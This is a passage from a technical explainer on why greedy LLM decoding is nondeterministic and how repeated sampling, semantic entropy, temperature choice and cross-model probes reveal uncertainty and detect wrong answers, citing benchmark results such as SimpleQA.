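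The company measured the effect by running Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each run used the same prompt, which asked about the physicist Richard Feynman, and produced 1,000 tokens. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

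The company then replaced the routines that add up long lists of numbers with versions that add in the same order for every batch size. For example, when the network combines information from all the earlier tokens, ordinary software might divide 1,000 items into four parts of 250, or into more or fewer parts, depending on how many cores are free. The new version always uses parts of 256, with a shorter one at the end. With these routines, all 1,000 runs produced the same text.

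The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, the standard software generated 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 1.6 times as long as the standard software. The company had not put much effort into speed, so the lasting slowdown is probably smaller.

### What a reversal shows about the model

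Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the most likely token changed between two runs of the same prompt on different hardware setups. In the first run, the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a difference of 0.125 between the two tokens' raw scores. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so if the scores were in that range, the two runs differed by a single rounding step.

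In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models greedily on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format that keeps slightly more digits. Depending on the model and the task, the two formats produced different texts for 49% to 100% of the prompts. With TinyLlama, a small model, the texts differed for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. At the token where they first differed, the median gap between the two highest scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the scores were exactly tied. For prompts that gave identical texts, the median gap at comparable positions was about 5.9. Rounding errors built up by a similar amount in both groups, so whether the texts differed depended on how close the two highest scores were.

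A reversal is therefore evidence of a close choice between two tokens. Close choices are common enough to affect most long texts. Du and colleagues found that the two highest scores were within 0.001 of each other at roughly 1% of steps, which would mean about ten such steps in a text of 1,000 tokens. Once one of these choices goes the other way, the network's input is different at every later step, and a new series of close choices follows. This helps explain how one prompt could produce 80 texts.

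Many of these choices affect only the wording. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the Feynman sentence are true. Du and colleagues found the same on programming tasks by running the code a model wrote. For one three-billion-parameter model, the two formats produced identical text on only 26.2% of the tasks, but on 97.6% either both programs passed the tests or both failed. But when the same model worked through school math problems step by step, changing the format changed whether the final answer was right on 19% of them.

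The frequency of each version does not estimate the model's probabilities. If the 1,000 Feynman texts had been sampled at temperature 1, the 992 runs with "Queens" would suggest a probability of about 99%. Greedy decoding picks "Queens" whenever its score is even slightly higher, so the count depends on how often the batch size changed which token scored higher. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.49 each could split the runs 992 to 8, 500 to 500, or not at all, and the split could change with the traffic on the server.

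Suppose the openings "In" and "It" have probabilities of 0.376 and 0.374, and greedy decoding gives answer A when "In" comes out ahead and answer B when "It" does. A server might return A in 992 of 1,000 runs even though B holds 71% of the probability. A user who mistook those runs for samples would conclude that the model was almost certain of A.

Even when two scores are fairly close, rounding may never change which one is higher. Du and colleagues estimate that changing the number format typically shifts a score by about 0.026. In the painter question, the scores for Lyon and Nice differ by 0.13, five times as much, so even a server with no fix might return Lyon in all 1,000 runs.

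Answers may also vary because the service ignores the temperature setting, so a user should check this before attributing the variation to rounding. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to zero on every request. But OpenAI's reasoning models sampled at their own default, and the intermediary service that passed on the requests reported no error. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model states that the setting has no effect. Such a model's answers differ mainly because of ordinary sampling, so their frequencies give information about its probabilities at whatever temperature the provider has chosen.

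### Reasoning models and numerical precision

Models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer are especially sensitive to rounding. The main evidence comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Yuan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. They tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They ran every model greedily in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

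The table shows the standard deviation of the results (their typical distance from the average) across the 12 setups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. FP32 is a 32-bit format with about seven significant decimal digits.

| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (points) | Accuracy in FP32 (points) | Length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 |
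| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 119 |

On a 30-problem test, each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points corresponds to almost three problems. On the 500-problem MATH-500, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points. The effect on the score looks larger on a small test, but more than 90% of the MATH-500 responses still differed between setups in BF16.

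Reasoning models vary more partly because their answers are longer. Yuan and colleagues let them write up to 32,768 tokens and limited the ordinary models to 2,048, so the reasoning models had many more chances for the two most probable tokens to swap order, and more text afterwards in which the effects of a swap could grow. They also found that these two tokens were often almost equally probable in reasoning models. Their experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

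They warn that researchers who repeat a test and report the spread of the scores may mistake rounding effects for the model's own uncertainty, and so badly overestimate that uncertainty. The greedy runs used no sampling, so rounding caused all the variation. How far the scores moved still depended on the model, because a reversal can change a score only if one branch leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one.

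Running everything in FP32 nearly eliminated the differences. Only 2.2% of the MATH-500 responses differed between setups. But FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16, so Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the network's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the responses differed. Du and colleagues tried recomputing only the final scores in FP32, and only when the top two were within 0.001 of each other. This added less than 4% to the running time and raised the share of texts that were identical across the two 16-bit formats by up to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

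Higher numerical precision makes greedy decoding choose the same token each time, but it doesn't widen the gap between the leading tokens. Yuan and colleagues found narrow gaps between the reasoning models' leading tokens in FP32, even though accuracy on AIME 2024 in that format was the same across all 12 setups.

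## How repeated sampling exposes the hidden spread

Ten runs of the painter question at temperature 1 might return Lyon five times, Nice three times and Lille twice, which would show that the model has no settled answer. This check doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so it works on any service that samples, including those where users can't set the temperature. The only added expense is paying for the extra answers.

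Comparing ten answers by eye is practical for one question but not for thousands. Kuhn and colleagues automated the comparison. Their method samples several answers, groups them by meaning, calculates each group's share of the answers, and computes the entropy of those shares to estimate the semantic entropy.

### From ten answers to one number

Suppose the ten runs of the painter question produce these texts:

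| Text | Times | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 2 | Lyon |
| He was born in Lyon. | 2 | Lyon |
| Lyon, France | 1 | Lyon |
| Nice | 2 | Nice |
| He was born in Nice. | 1 | Nice |
| Lille | 1 | Lille |
| The painter was born in Lille. | 1 | Lille |

There are seven wordings but only three meanings, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 log2 0.5 + 0.3 log2 0.3 + 0.2 log2 0.2) = 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 bits

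The same calculation on the seven wordings gives 2.72 bits, so almost half of that figure reflects word choice. The estimate from the ten samples is close to the model's true entropy of 1.56 bits.

With ten samples, the entropy estimate ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to log2 10 = 3.32 bits, when they all differ. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which gives a score from 0 to 1 meant to be comparable across sample sizes. The scores are comparable at the two extremes but not in between, because once the samples include all the likely answers, the entropy stops growing while the logarithm keeps rising. The painter question would score 0.45 with ten samples and about 0.23 with a hundred, although the model is no more certain.

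Grouping the answers is the hard step. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "He was born in Lyon" entails "He was born in France", but not the reverse, so a program would put them in separate groups. The word "Lyon" alone entails nothing, so the program attaches the question to both answers before comparing them.

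Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to recognize entailment, to compare the answers. Their program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, which take far less computing than generating the answers. The researchers labeled 300 cases by hand for each of two question sets, and the program was right in about 93% of the cases for one set and 95% for the other.

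Some grouping mistakes are systematic. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked when a British satellite television service launched and sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The exact date entails the year, but the year does not entail the exact date, so the program put the answers in separate groups and the model looked uncertain. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that entailment classifiers often separate "20" from "twenty" and merge dates that are merely close. To reduce these errors, the researchers convert numbers and dates to a standard form before grouping. Wrongly splitting a group raises the measured entropy, and wrongly merging two groups lowers it.

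The shares can come from counts, as in the example. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy and use it when a service's probabilities are unavailable. Their standard version adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each group, after adjusting for length so that long answers do not count for less. The two versions performed about equally well in their tests.

### The original experiments

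Researchers usually judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1.

| | Kuhn and colleagues (2023) | Farquhar and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT, 2.7 to 30 billion parameters | Llama 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct, 7 to 70 billion parameters |
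| Questions | TriviaQA (trivia) and CoQA (about a supplied passage) | TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (Google searches) and SVAMP (arithmetic) |
| Samples per question | 10 | 10 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answer judged right or wrong | separate beam search with five candidates | separate sample at temperature 0.1 |
| AUROC | 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, largest model | 0.79, average of 30 pairs of model and question set |

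Both studies used the ten samples only to measure uncertainty. They graded an answer from a separate run that strongly favored likely text, much as greedy decoding does. The experiments therefore come close to testing whether disagreement among samples can indicate that a temperature-zero answer is wrong.

Uncertainty scores from repeated sampling can help tell wrong answers from right ones, though far from perfectly. In the 2024 study, they had an AUROC of 0.79, which means that when a wrong answer is paired with a right one, the wrong answer gets the lower uncertainty score about one time in five. Asking the model whether its answer was true did worse, at 0.70, as did a classifier trained on the model's internal states, at 0.69.

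Grouping answers by meaning helps more when a model can word its answers more freely. TriviaQA answers are usually a word or a short phrase, and in the 2023 study entropy over exact wordings had an AUROC of 0.80 there, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for complete sentences, the scores were 0.69 for exact wordings and 0.79 for semantic entropy. Counting the groups also worked fairly well for short answers. On TriviaQA, ten samples from the largest OPT model fell into an average of 3.9 groups when its judged answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right, and this count alone had an AUROC of 0.79.

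Farquhar and colleagues also restricted their sampler in a way that hides some of the spread. At each step it drew only from the 50 most likely tokens and, among those, only from the smallest set with a combined probability of at least 90%. If a one-token answer had a probability of 92%, this sampler would return it every time, while unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 would return something else about 8% of the time.

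### Results on newer models

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on four later models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They graded each model's greedy answer and computed semantic entropy from 15 samples at temperature 0.5. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy detected errors that varied from sample to sample with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but it was close to guessing or worse at detecting wrong answers that every sample repeated.

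The scores are high partly because an error went into the varying category only if the samples disagreed, so a measure of disagreement was bound to do well on it. But the split helps explain the average of 0.79 in the 2024 study, which counted both kinds of error together. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues regarded their figure as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

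Semantic entropy measures the spread of the model's answers to a question, so it does not show whether the greedy answer is also the most common one among the samples. In the earlier example with three openings, greedy decoding answers A, while about 70% of samples answer B. The entropy is 0.89 bits, and it would be the same if greedy decoding had answered B. A user can detect this kind of mismatch by counting how many samples match the greedy answer.

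Lamb and colleagues took the final answer from the largest group of sampled answers instead of from a greedy run. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters, drawing ten samples per question at a temperature fitted to questions with known answers. For Qwen2.5, this raised the AUROC of count-based semantic entropy from 0.71 to 0.78 on SQuAD, where this study supplied the passages. The gain was about 0.01 or less on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

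### Long texts

A biography of eight sentences contains many claims, and two samples will rarely agree on all of them. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, therefore score each sentence separately. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, at temperature zero, and then drew 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. In the most accurate variant, they ask ChatGPT whether each of the 20 versions, taken one at a time, supports a given sentence of the main passage. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over all 20 versions.

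Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing would score 73 out of 100 here. Their method scored 93.4, while the average log probability of each sentence's tokens in the original passage scored 83.2. The method takes a lot of computation, since an average passage has eight sentences and needs 160 comparisons. A variant that takes much less computation looks for the word in each sentence that is rarest across all the versions, and it scored 85.6. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, builds on that idea by pooling the counts of words with very similar meanings.

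A true sentence can be missing from most of the other versions, because one biography may describe a person's family and another their career. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by turning each claim into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score is the average semantic entropy over the six questions, with the original claim counted as a fourth answer to each. This score identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true. Most of the method's errors came from poorly targeted questions.

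### How many samples are enough

If a model splits 60/40 between two answers, five samples all agree with probability 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, so about 9% of such questions would look settled. The table extends the calculation and adds the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimated share and the true one. For a share p and k samples, it is √(p(1 − p)/k).

| Samples | All agree, 60/40 split | All agree, 90/10 split | Standard error for a 40% share |
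|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.8% | 59% | 22 points |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% | 15 points |
| 20 | 0.004% | 12% | 11 points |
| 100 | almost never | 0.003% | 5 points |

When a model's answers to a question split 60/40, ten samples are enough to show that the answer is unsettled but too few to measure the split precisely. An answer with a true share of 40% could easily appear in 20% or 60% of the samples. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, so reducing it to about one percentage point would take 2,400.

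A model can give the same answer in every sample even when other answers have substantial probability. An answer with a probability of only 74% will still appear in all ten samples about 5% of the time. Someone who sees ten identical answers can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that all other answers together have at most about 26% of the probability.

Entropy estimates from small samples are also too low on average. Answers that never turn up are counted as having no probability, and chance variation tends to make the shares look more uneven than they are. For the painter question, the estimate from ten samples averages about 1.4 bits, compared with the true 1.56. The error is much larger when a model has many possible answers. Thirty equally likely answers have an entropy of 4.9 bits, but an estimate from ten samples cannot exceed 3.32.

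*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirmed this shortfall on real model outputs by comparing estimates from 5 to 100 samples, and proposed a correction. *SENECA* (2026) proposed another, which estimates the total probability of answers that have not appeared yet. In simulations on 72 distributions, it was more accurate than existing methods for small samples. The problem is harder when the program that matches answers by meaning is unreliable. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) proves that the difficulty then depends on how many meanings may be rare, and that far fewer samples are enough when only a few may be.

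In published tests, a small number of samples works well. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples on CoQA and found no significant improvement beyond 10. Lamb and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 25 for a Llama model and saw little change in AUROC, although the largest group's share of the samples matched actual accuracy more closely as the number rose to about 10. SelfCheckGPT's scores correlated with human ratings of whole passages at 0.76 with 4 samples and 0.78 with 20.

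These results are compatible with the arithmetic, because AUROC measures only how well a method ranks answers across a large set. If samples tend to disagree much more when the answer is wrong, even rough estimates will rank most pairs of right and wrong answers correctly. But a person with one question has only one rough estimate, which may be far off.

Sampling takes less compute if the program stops once it has enough information. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) draws answers only until its estimate of the entropy reaches a chosen precision, so the number of samples varies by question. Even a simple rule that stops at the first disagreement would save many samples on the painter question, where at least two of the first three answers disagree 88% of the time. The rule would save nothing on most questions with a settled answer, because all the samples would agree until the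 program reached its sample limit.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) steers the model toward answers that differ in meaning from those it has already given. This finds alternatives faster, but simply counting the answers would be misleading, because steering makes rare ones appear more often than the model would otherwise produce them. By contrast, when Kuhn and colleagues steered toward likely texts with a form of beam search, the answers were much more alike and AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.74.

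### How the sampling temperature changes the reading

Samples show the answer distribution at the temperature used to draw them. If a model splits its probability 80/20 between two one-token answers at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the split to 94/6. The chance that 15 samples all agree then rises from about 4% to 40%.

| Temperature | Share of the leading answer | 15 samples all agree | Entropy (bits) |
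|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 72% | 0.7% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 80% | 4% | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 88% | 14% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 40% | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

Someone who samples 15 times at temperature 0.1 and gets 15 identical answers has learned almost nothing about a split like this one. Tan and colleagues also used temperature 0.5 to decide which errors were the same in every sample, and some of those errors would probably have varied at temperature 1. *HACK* (2025) observed this effect in Mistral models, where more of the wrong answers looked certain at 0.5 than at 1.

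With longer answers, lowering the temperature can change which answer is most likely, as in the example with three openings. In that example, ten samples at temperature 0.1 would usually give a majority for A and appear to confirm the greedy answer.

Sampling at temperature 1 with no further restrictions is therefore the way to find out what greedy decoding hid. The best temperature for predicting errors may be different. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC at 0.5 on both question sets. Raising the temperature made the sampled answers more varied but less accurate, and 0.5 was the best compromise. At 1.5, many answers on CoQA were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the grouping program was right only 61% of the time.

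Not all later results favor sampling at low temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues found that their method was not very sensitive to the sampling details. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), three quality scores for semantic entropy on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model improved each time the temperature rose, from 0.3 to 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4, although the differences between neighboring temperatures were mostly within the margin of error. The choice of model may explain the disagreement. OPT is a base model, while the Llama model was further trained as an assistant. Such training often makes models overconfident, which would make a higher temperature more useful.

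Lamb and colleagues compared sampling temperatures of 1 and 0.5 with a fitted temperature. The table shows their results for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with each group's share calculated from counts. Calibration error is the average gap between the largest group's share and its accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC is calculated for the greedy answer.

| Questions | AUROC at 1 / 0.5 / fitted | Calibration error at 1 / 0.5 / fitted |
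|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 / 0.833 / 0.849 | 0.308 / 0.165 / 0.080 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 / 0.749 / 0.758 | 0.487 / 0.319 / 0.155 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 / 0.653 / 0.707 | 0.051 / 0.050 / 0.058 |

The fitted temperature gave the best AUROC on all three sets and much better calibration on two. The results at temperature 0.5 are harder to explain. Qwen answered only about a third of the Natural Questions correctly, so a calibration error of 0.487 at temperature 1 must mean that its samples agreed far too often. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 should increase both the agreement and the error, but the reported error falls to 0.319. A setting that flattened the probabilities would produce this pattern. The results are therefore good evidence for fitting the temperature, but weak evidence that sampling at 0.5 is better than at 1.

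Lowering the temperature understates the spread, but it does not always make the samples less useful. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled five answers after each step of a model's reasoning and checked whether the entropy moved steadily in one direction. Accuracy was higher for solutions with a steady trend, by 23 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0. Higher temperatures gave no consistent advantage.

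The distortion affects the frequencies a user gets by counting sampled answers, but usually not the log probabilities that some services return with the text. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), common systems, including OpenAI's API, typically compute these log probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature they use to pick the tokens.

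### How the decoding method changes uncertainty estimates

The choice of decoding method matters even among deterministic methods. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, compared greedy decoding with eight other deterministic methods on trivia, summarization, translation and programming. They drew no samples and estimated uncertainty from the token probabilities of each generated text. Their score, the prediction–rejection ratio, measures how well discarding the most uncertain outputs first removes the worst ones. A perfect ordering scores 100, and a negative score means that the better outputs tended to look more uncertain.

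For a version of Llama 3 trained on human preferences, the average score based on the probability of the whole text was 23.6 with greedy decoding and 14.0 with beam search. Contrastive search, which penalizes tokens that would make the text repetitive, scored 24.0. It also scored higher than greedy decoding for the other two models in the main comparison, by about one point or less. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that this is because repetition makes language models overconfident.

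The task affected the scores more than the choice between those two methods did. With greedy decoding, the three models scored between 21 and 65 on trivia but between −31 and −11 on programming, where they tended to give higher probabilities to the programs that failed their tests.

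## How often the most common answer is wrong

Repeated sampling shows which answer a model gives most often, but checking whether that answer is right requires an answer key. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) built SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and checked whether a model's most common answers were right as often as their frequency suggested.

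### The SimpleQA experiment

Every SimpleQA question has a single answer that doesn't change over time. One is whom the British linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. A question was included only if two people independently found the same answer and at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. The second rule makes the test harder than everyday use, so its error rates are probably much higher than users normally see. The researchers estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

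The table shows how some models of the time did with one answer per question.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave fewer right answers than GPT-4o and o1-preview, but also fewer wrong ones, because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions.

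Wei and colleagues then measured the calibration of the four OpenAI models in two ways. First, they asked each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage, grouped the answers by stated confidence, and calculated the accuracy of each group. In every model, accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it. A model is therefore more likely to be right when it states 90% confidence than when it states 50%, but both figures overstate its accuracy.

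The other measure uses how often a model repeats an answer instead of its stated confidence. The researchers asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency in all four models. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so a most common answer that appeared in 70 of 100 samples was right about 70% of the time, and one that appeared in 40 was wrong about 60% of the time. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini on both measures, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini.

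o1-preview may be slightly less well calibrated than it appears. The program that tallied the answers counted two as the same only if their text matched, so "Lyon" and "Lyon, France" would count separately. This lowers the frequency of the top answer, which can make an overconfident model look well calibrated. The effect may be small because the questions have short answers, such as a name or a date.

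### Frequency and accuracy in 2026 models

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, repeated the comparison on five commercial models. They drew 50 answers per question and used GPT-5.4 to group them by meaning, which avoids the problem with text matching. The table covers SimpleQA and PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people, places and works. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the most common answer was correct. The other columns give the average gap, in percentage points, between accuracy and each measure of confidence.

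| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | Gap, frequency | Gap, stated | PopQA accuracy | Gap, frequency | Gap, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 20 | 52 | 39.9% | 27 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 35 | 20 | 50.5% | 40 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 18 | 38 | 50.8% | 31 | 46 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 22.9% | 36 | 61 | 40.9% | 31 | 43 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 52 | 60 | 38.9% | 48 | 47 |

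On SimpleQA, the most common answer was wrong more often than right for four of the five models. GPT-5.4's accuracy is below the 38.2% that GPT-4o reached in 2024, but this doesn't show a decline because the two studies used different prompts and scoring. Newer models have since replaced most of these five.

None of the five matched frequency to accuracy nearly as closely as o1-preview did in Wei and colleagues' results. Claude's most common answer on SimpleQA had an average frequency of 83.5% and was right 48.2% of the time. Even if every right answer had appeared in all 50 samples, the wrong ones would need an average frequency of 68% to bring the overall average to 83.5%. The researchers don't state the sampling temperature, and a low one would have made the samples agree more often.

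Chance explains only a little of the gap. Choosing the most frequent answer and measuring its frequency in the same samples overstates confidence, because which answer is most frequent depends partly on chance. In 50 samples of the painter question, the leading city's share averages about 43%, although no city has a true share above 40%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues therefore also chose the answer from 25 samples and measured its frequency in the other 25. This reduced the gap for every model on every question set, but never by more than two percentage points.

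Refusals could explain more of it, at least for Claude. The study grades each answer as either right or wrong, so a model that replied "I don't know" in 45 of 50 samples might count as very confident and wrong. Some Claude models decline often. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports results on a corrected, 1,000-question version of the test. When given only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 82%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refusals would also help explain why Claude's stated confidence was better calibrated than its frequencies. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), models nearly always state a confidence close to zero when they decline to answer.

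In August 2026 Epoch AI started telling models that a wrong guess isn't penalized and is more useful than "I don't know". Refusals fell from an average of 15% of questions to under 1%. The new instruction makes accuracy easier to compare between models, but it also replaces "I don't know" with a guess that looks like any other answer.

When models do answer, their stated confidence is still often too high. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* used SimpleQA's confidence prompt and found high confidence in wrong answers across model families. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies. When the relevant evidence was buried, the models stated confidence above 80 out of 100 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers and below 50 for only 15.

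### Errors that every sample repeats

A wrong answer may be the most common one even when the samples disagree, as a false "Lyon" would be if it made up 40% of them and no other answer made up more. Ten samples will almost always reveal that disagreement. But the model may also give the same wrong answer in every sample, and the samples then look just as they would for a question it reliably answers correctly.

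Tan and colleagues call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. If even one sample differs in meaning, they call the error inconsistent. At temperature 1, the samples for some self-consistent errors would probably vary.

The researchers counted errors of both kinds in nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 family with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four from the Llama family with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as common as in smaller models or slightly more common. Resampling therefore can't reveal as large a share of the errors in larger models.

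The count could stay steady even if larger models make different self-consistent errors from smaller ones. Suppose a small model gives a false answer 70% of the time and the true one 30%. A larger model might reverse those percentages, which removes an inconsistent error, or it might give the false answer 99% of the time, which makes the error self-consistent. It might also correct other errors that the small model repeated in every sample. Tan and colleagues report only totals for each model size, so their results can't show how often each of these changes happened.

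They also tested how well several methods detect the two kinds of error. The table below gives the methods' AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize errors from the model's internal activations.

| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
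| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The score of 0.46 for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. If all samples agree, an entropy computed from counts is zero, the lowest possible value. A wrong answer can then at best tie with a right one, and since ties count as half, the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. Some scores in the study are as high as 0.54, probably because its version of semantic entropy also uses the probabilities of the texts.

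The other rows are better evidence that these errors are hard to detect, because those methods don't depend on agreement between samples. Token probabilities and probes that read the network's activations both do much worse on self-consistent errors. The probes still do much better than guessing, so the activations contain some information about these errors that repeated answers don't. To use it, a developer needs access to the activations and a set of questions with known answers.

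### Asking a different model

Different models often make different mistakes. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation. A user who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to doubt it.

Tan and colleagues measured how often two models share a self-consistent error, meaning a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. In the other 90.4%, Llama may have been right, given a different wrong answer, or varied between samples. In most of these cases, comparing the two models' answers would have shown a disagreement that more samples from Qwen alone were unlikely to reveal.

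To use this, the researchers had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, and trained another probe on the second model's activations. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × s_own + λ × s_other

Here s_own comes from the probe on the model that generated the answer, s_other from the probe on the second model, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers chose on separate questions. With Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on self-consistent science errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The second model processes the answer once and generates no text, so this method takes much less computation than drawing ten or twenty more samples.

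The next table shows the effect of different second models when Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers. Its own probe scored 0.825.

| Second model | Weight on the second model | Second probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Even a checker less than half the size of the model that wrote the answer helped. With the largest Qwen model as the checker, the best weight was 1, so the smaller model's own activations added nothing. At both sizes, a Llama model helped more than a Qwen model, as one would expect if related models share more of their errors. But the differences between families are only about one percentage point and come from one set of questions.

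A user without access to activations can still ask two models from different companies the same question. If they disagree on a question like the painter's, at least one is wrong, although the user can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between two samples from one model, but both models may have learned the same error if it was common in their training text.

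### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

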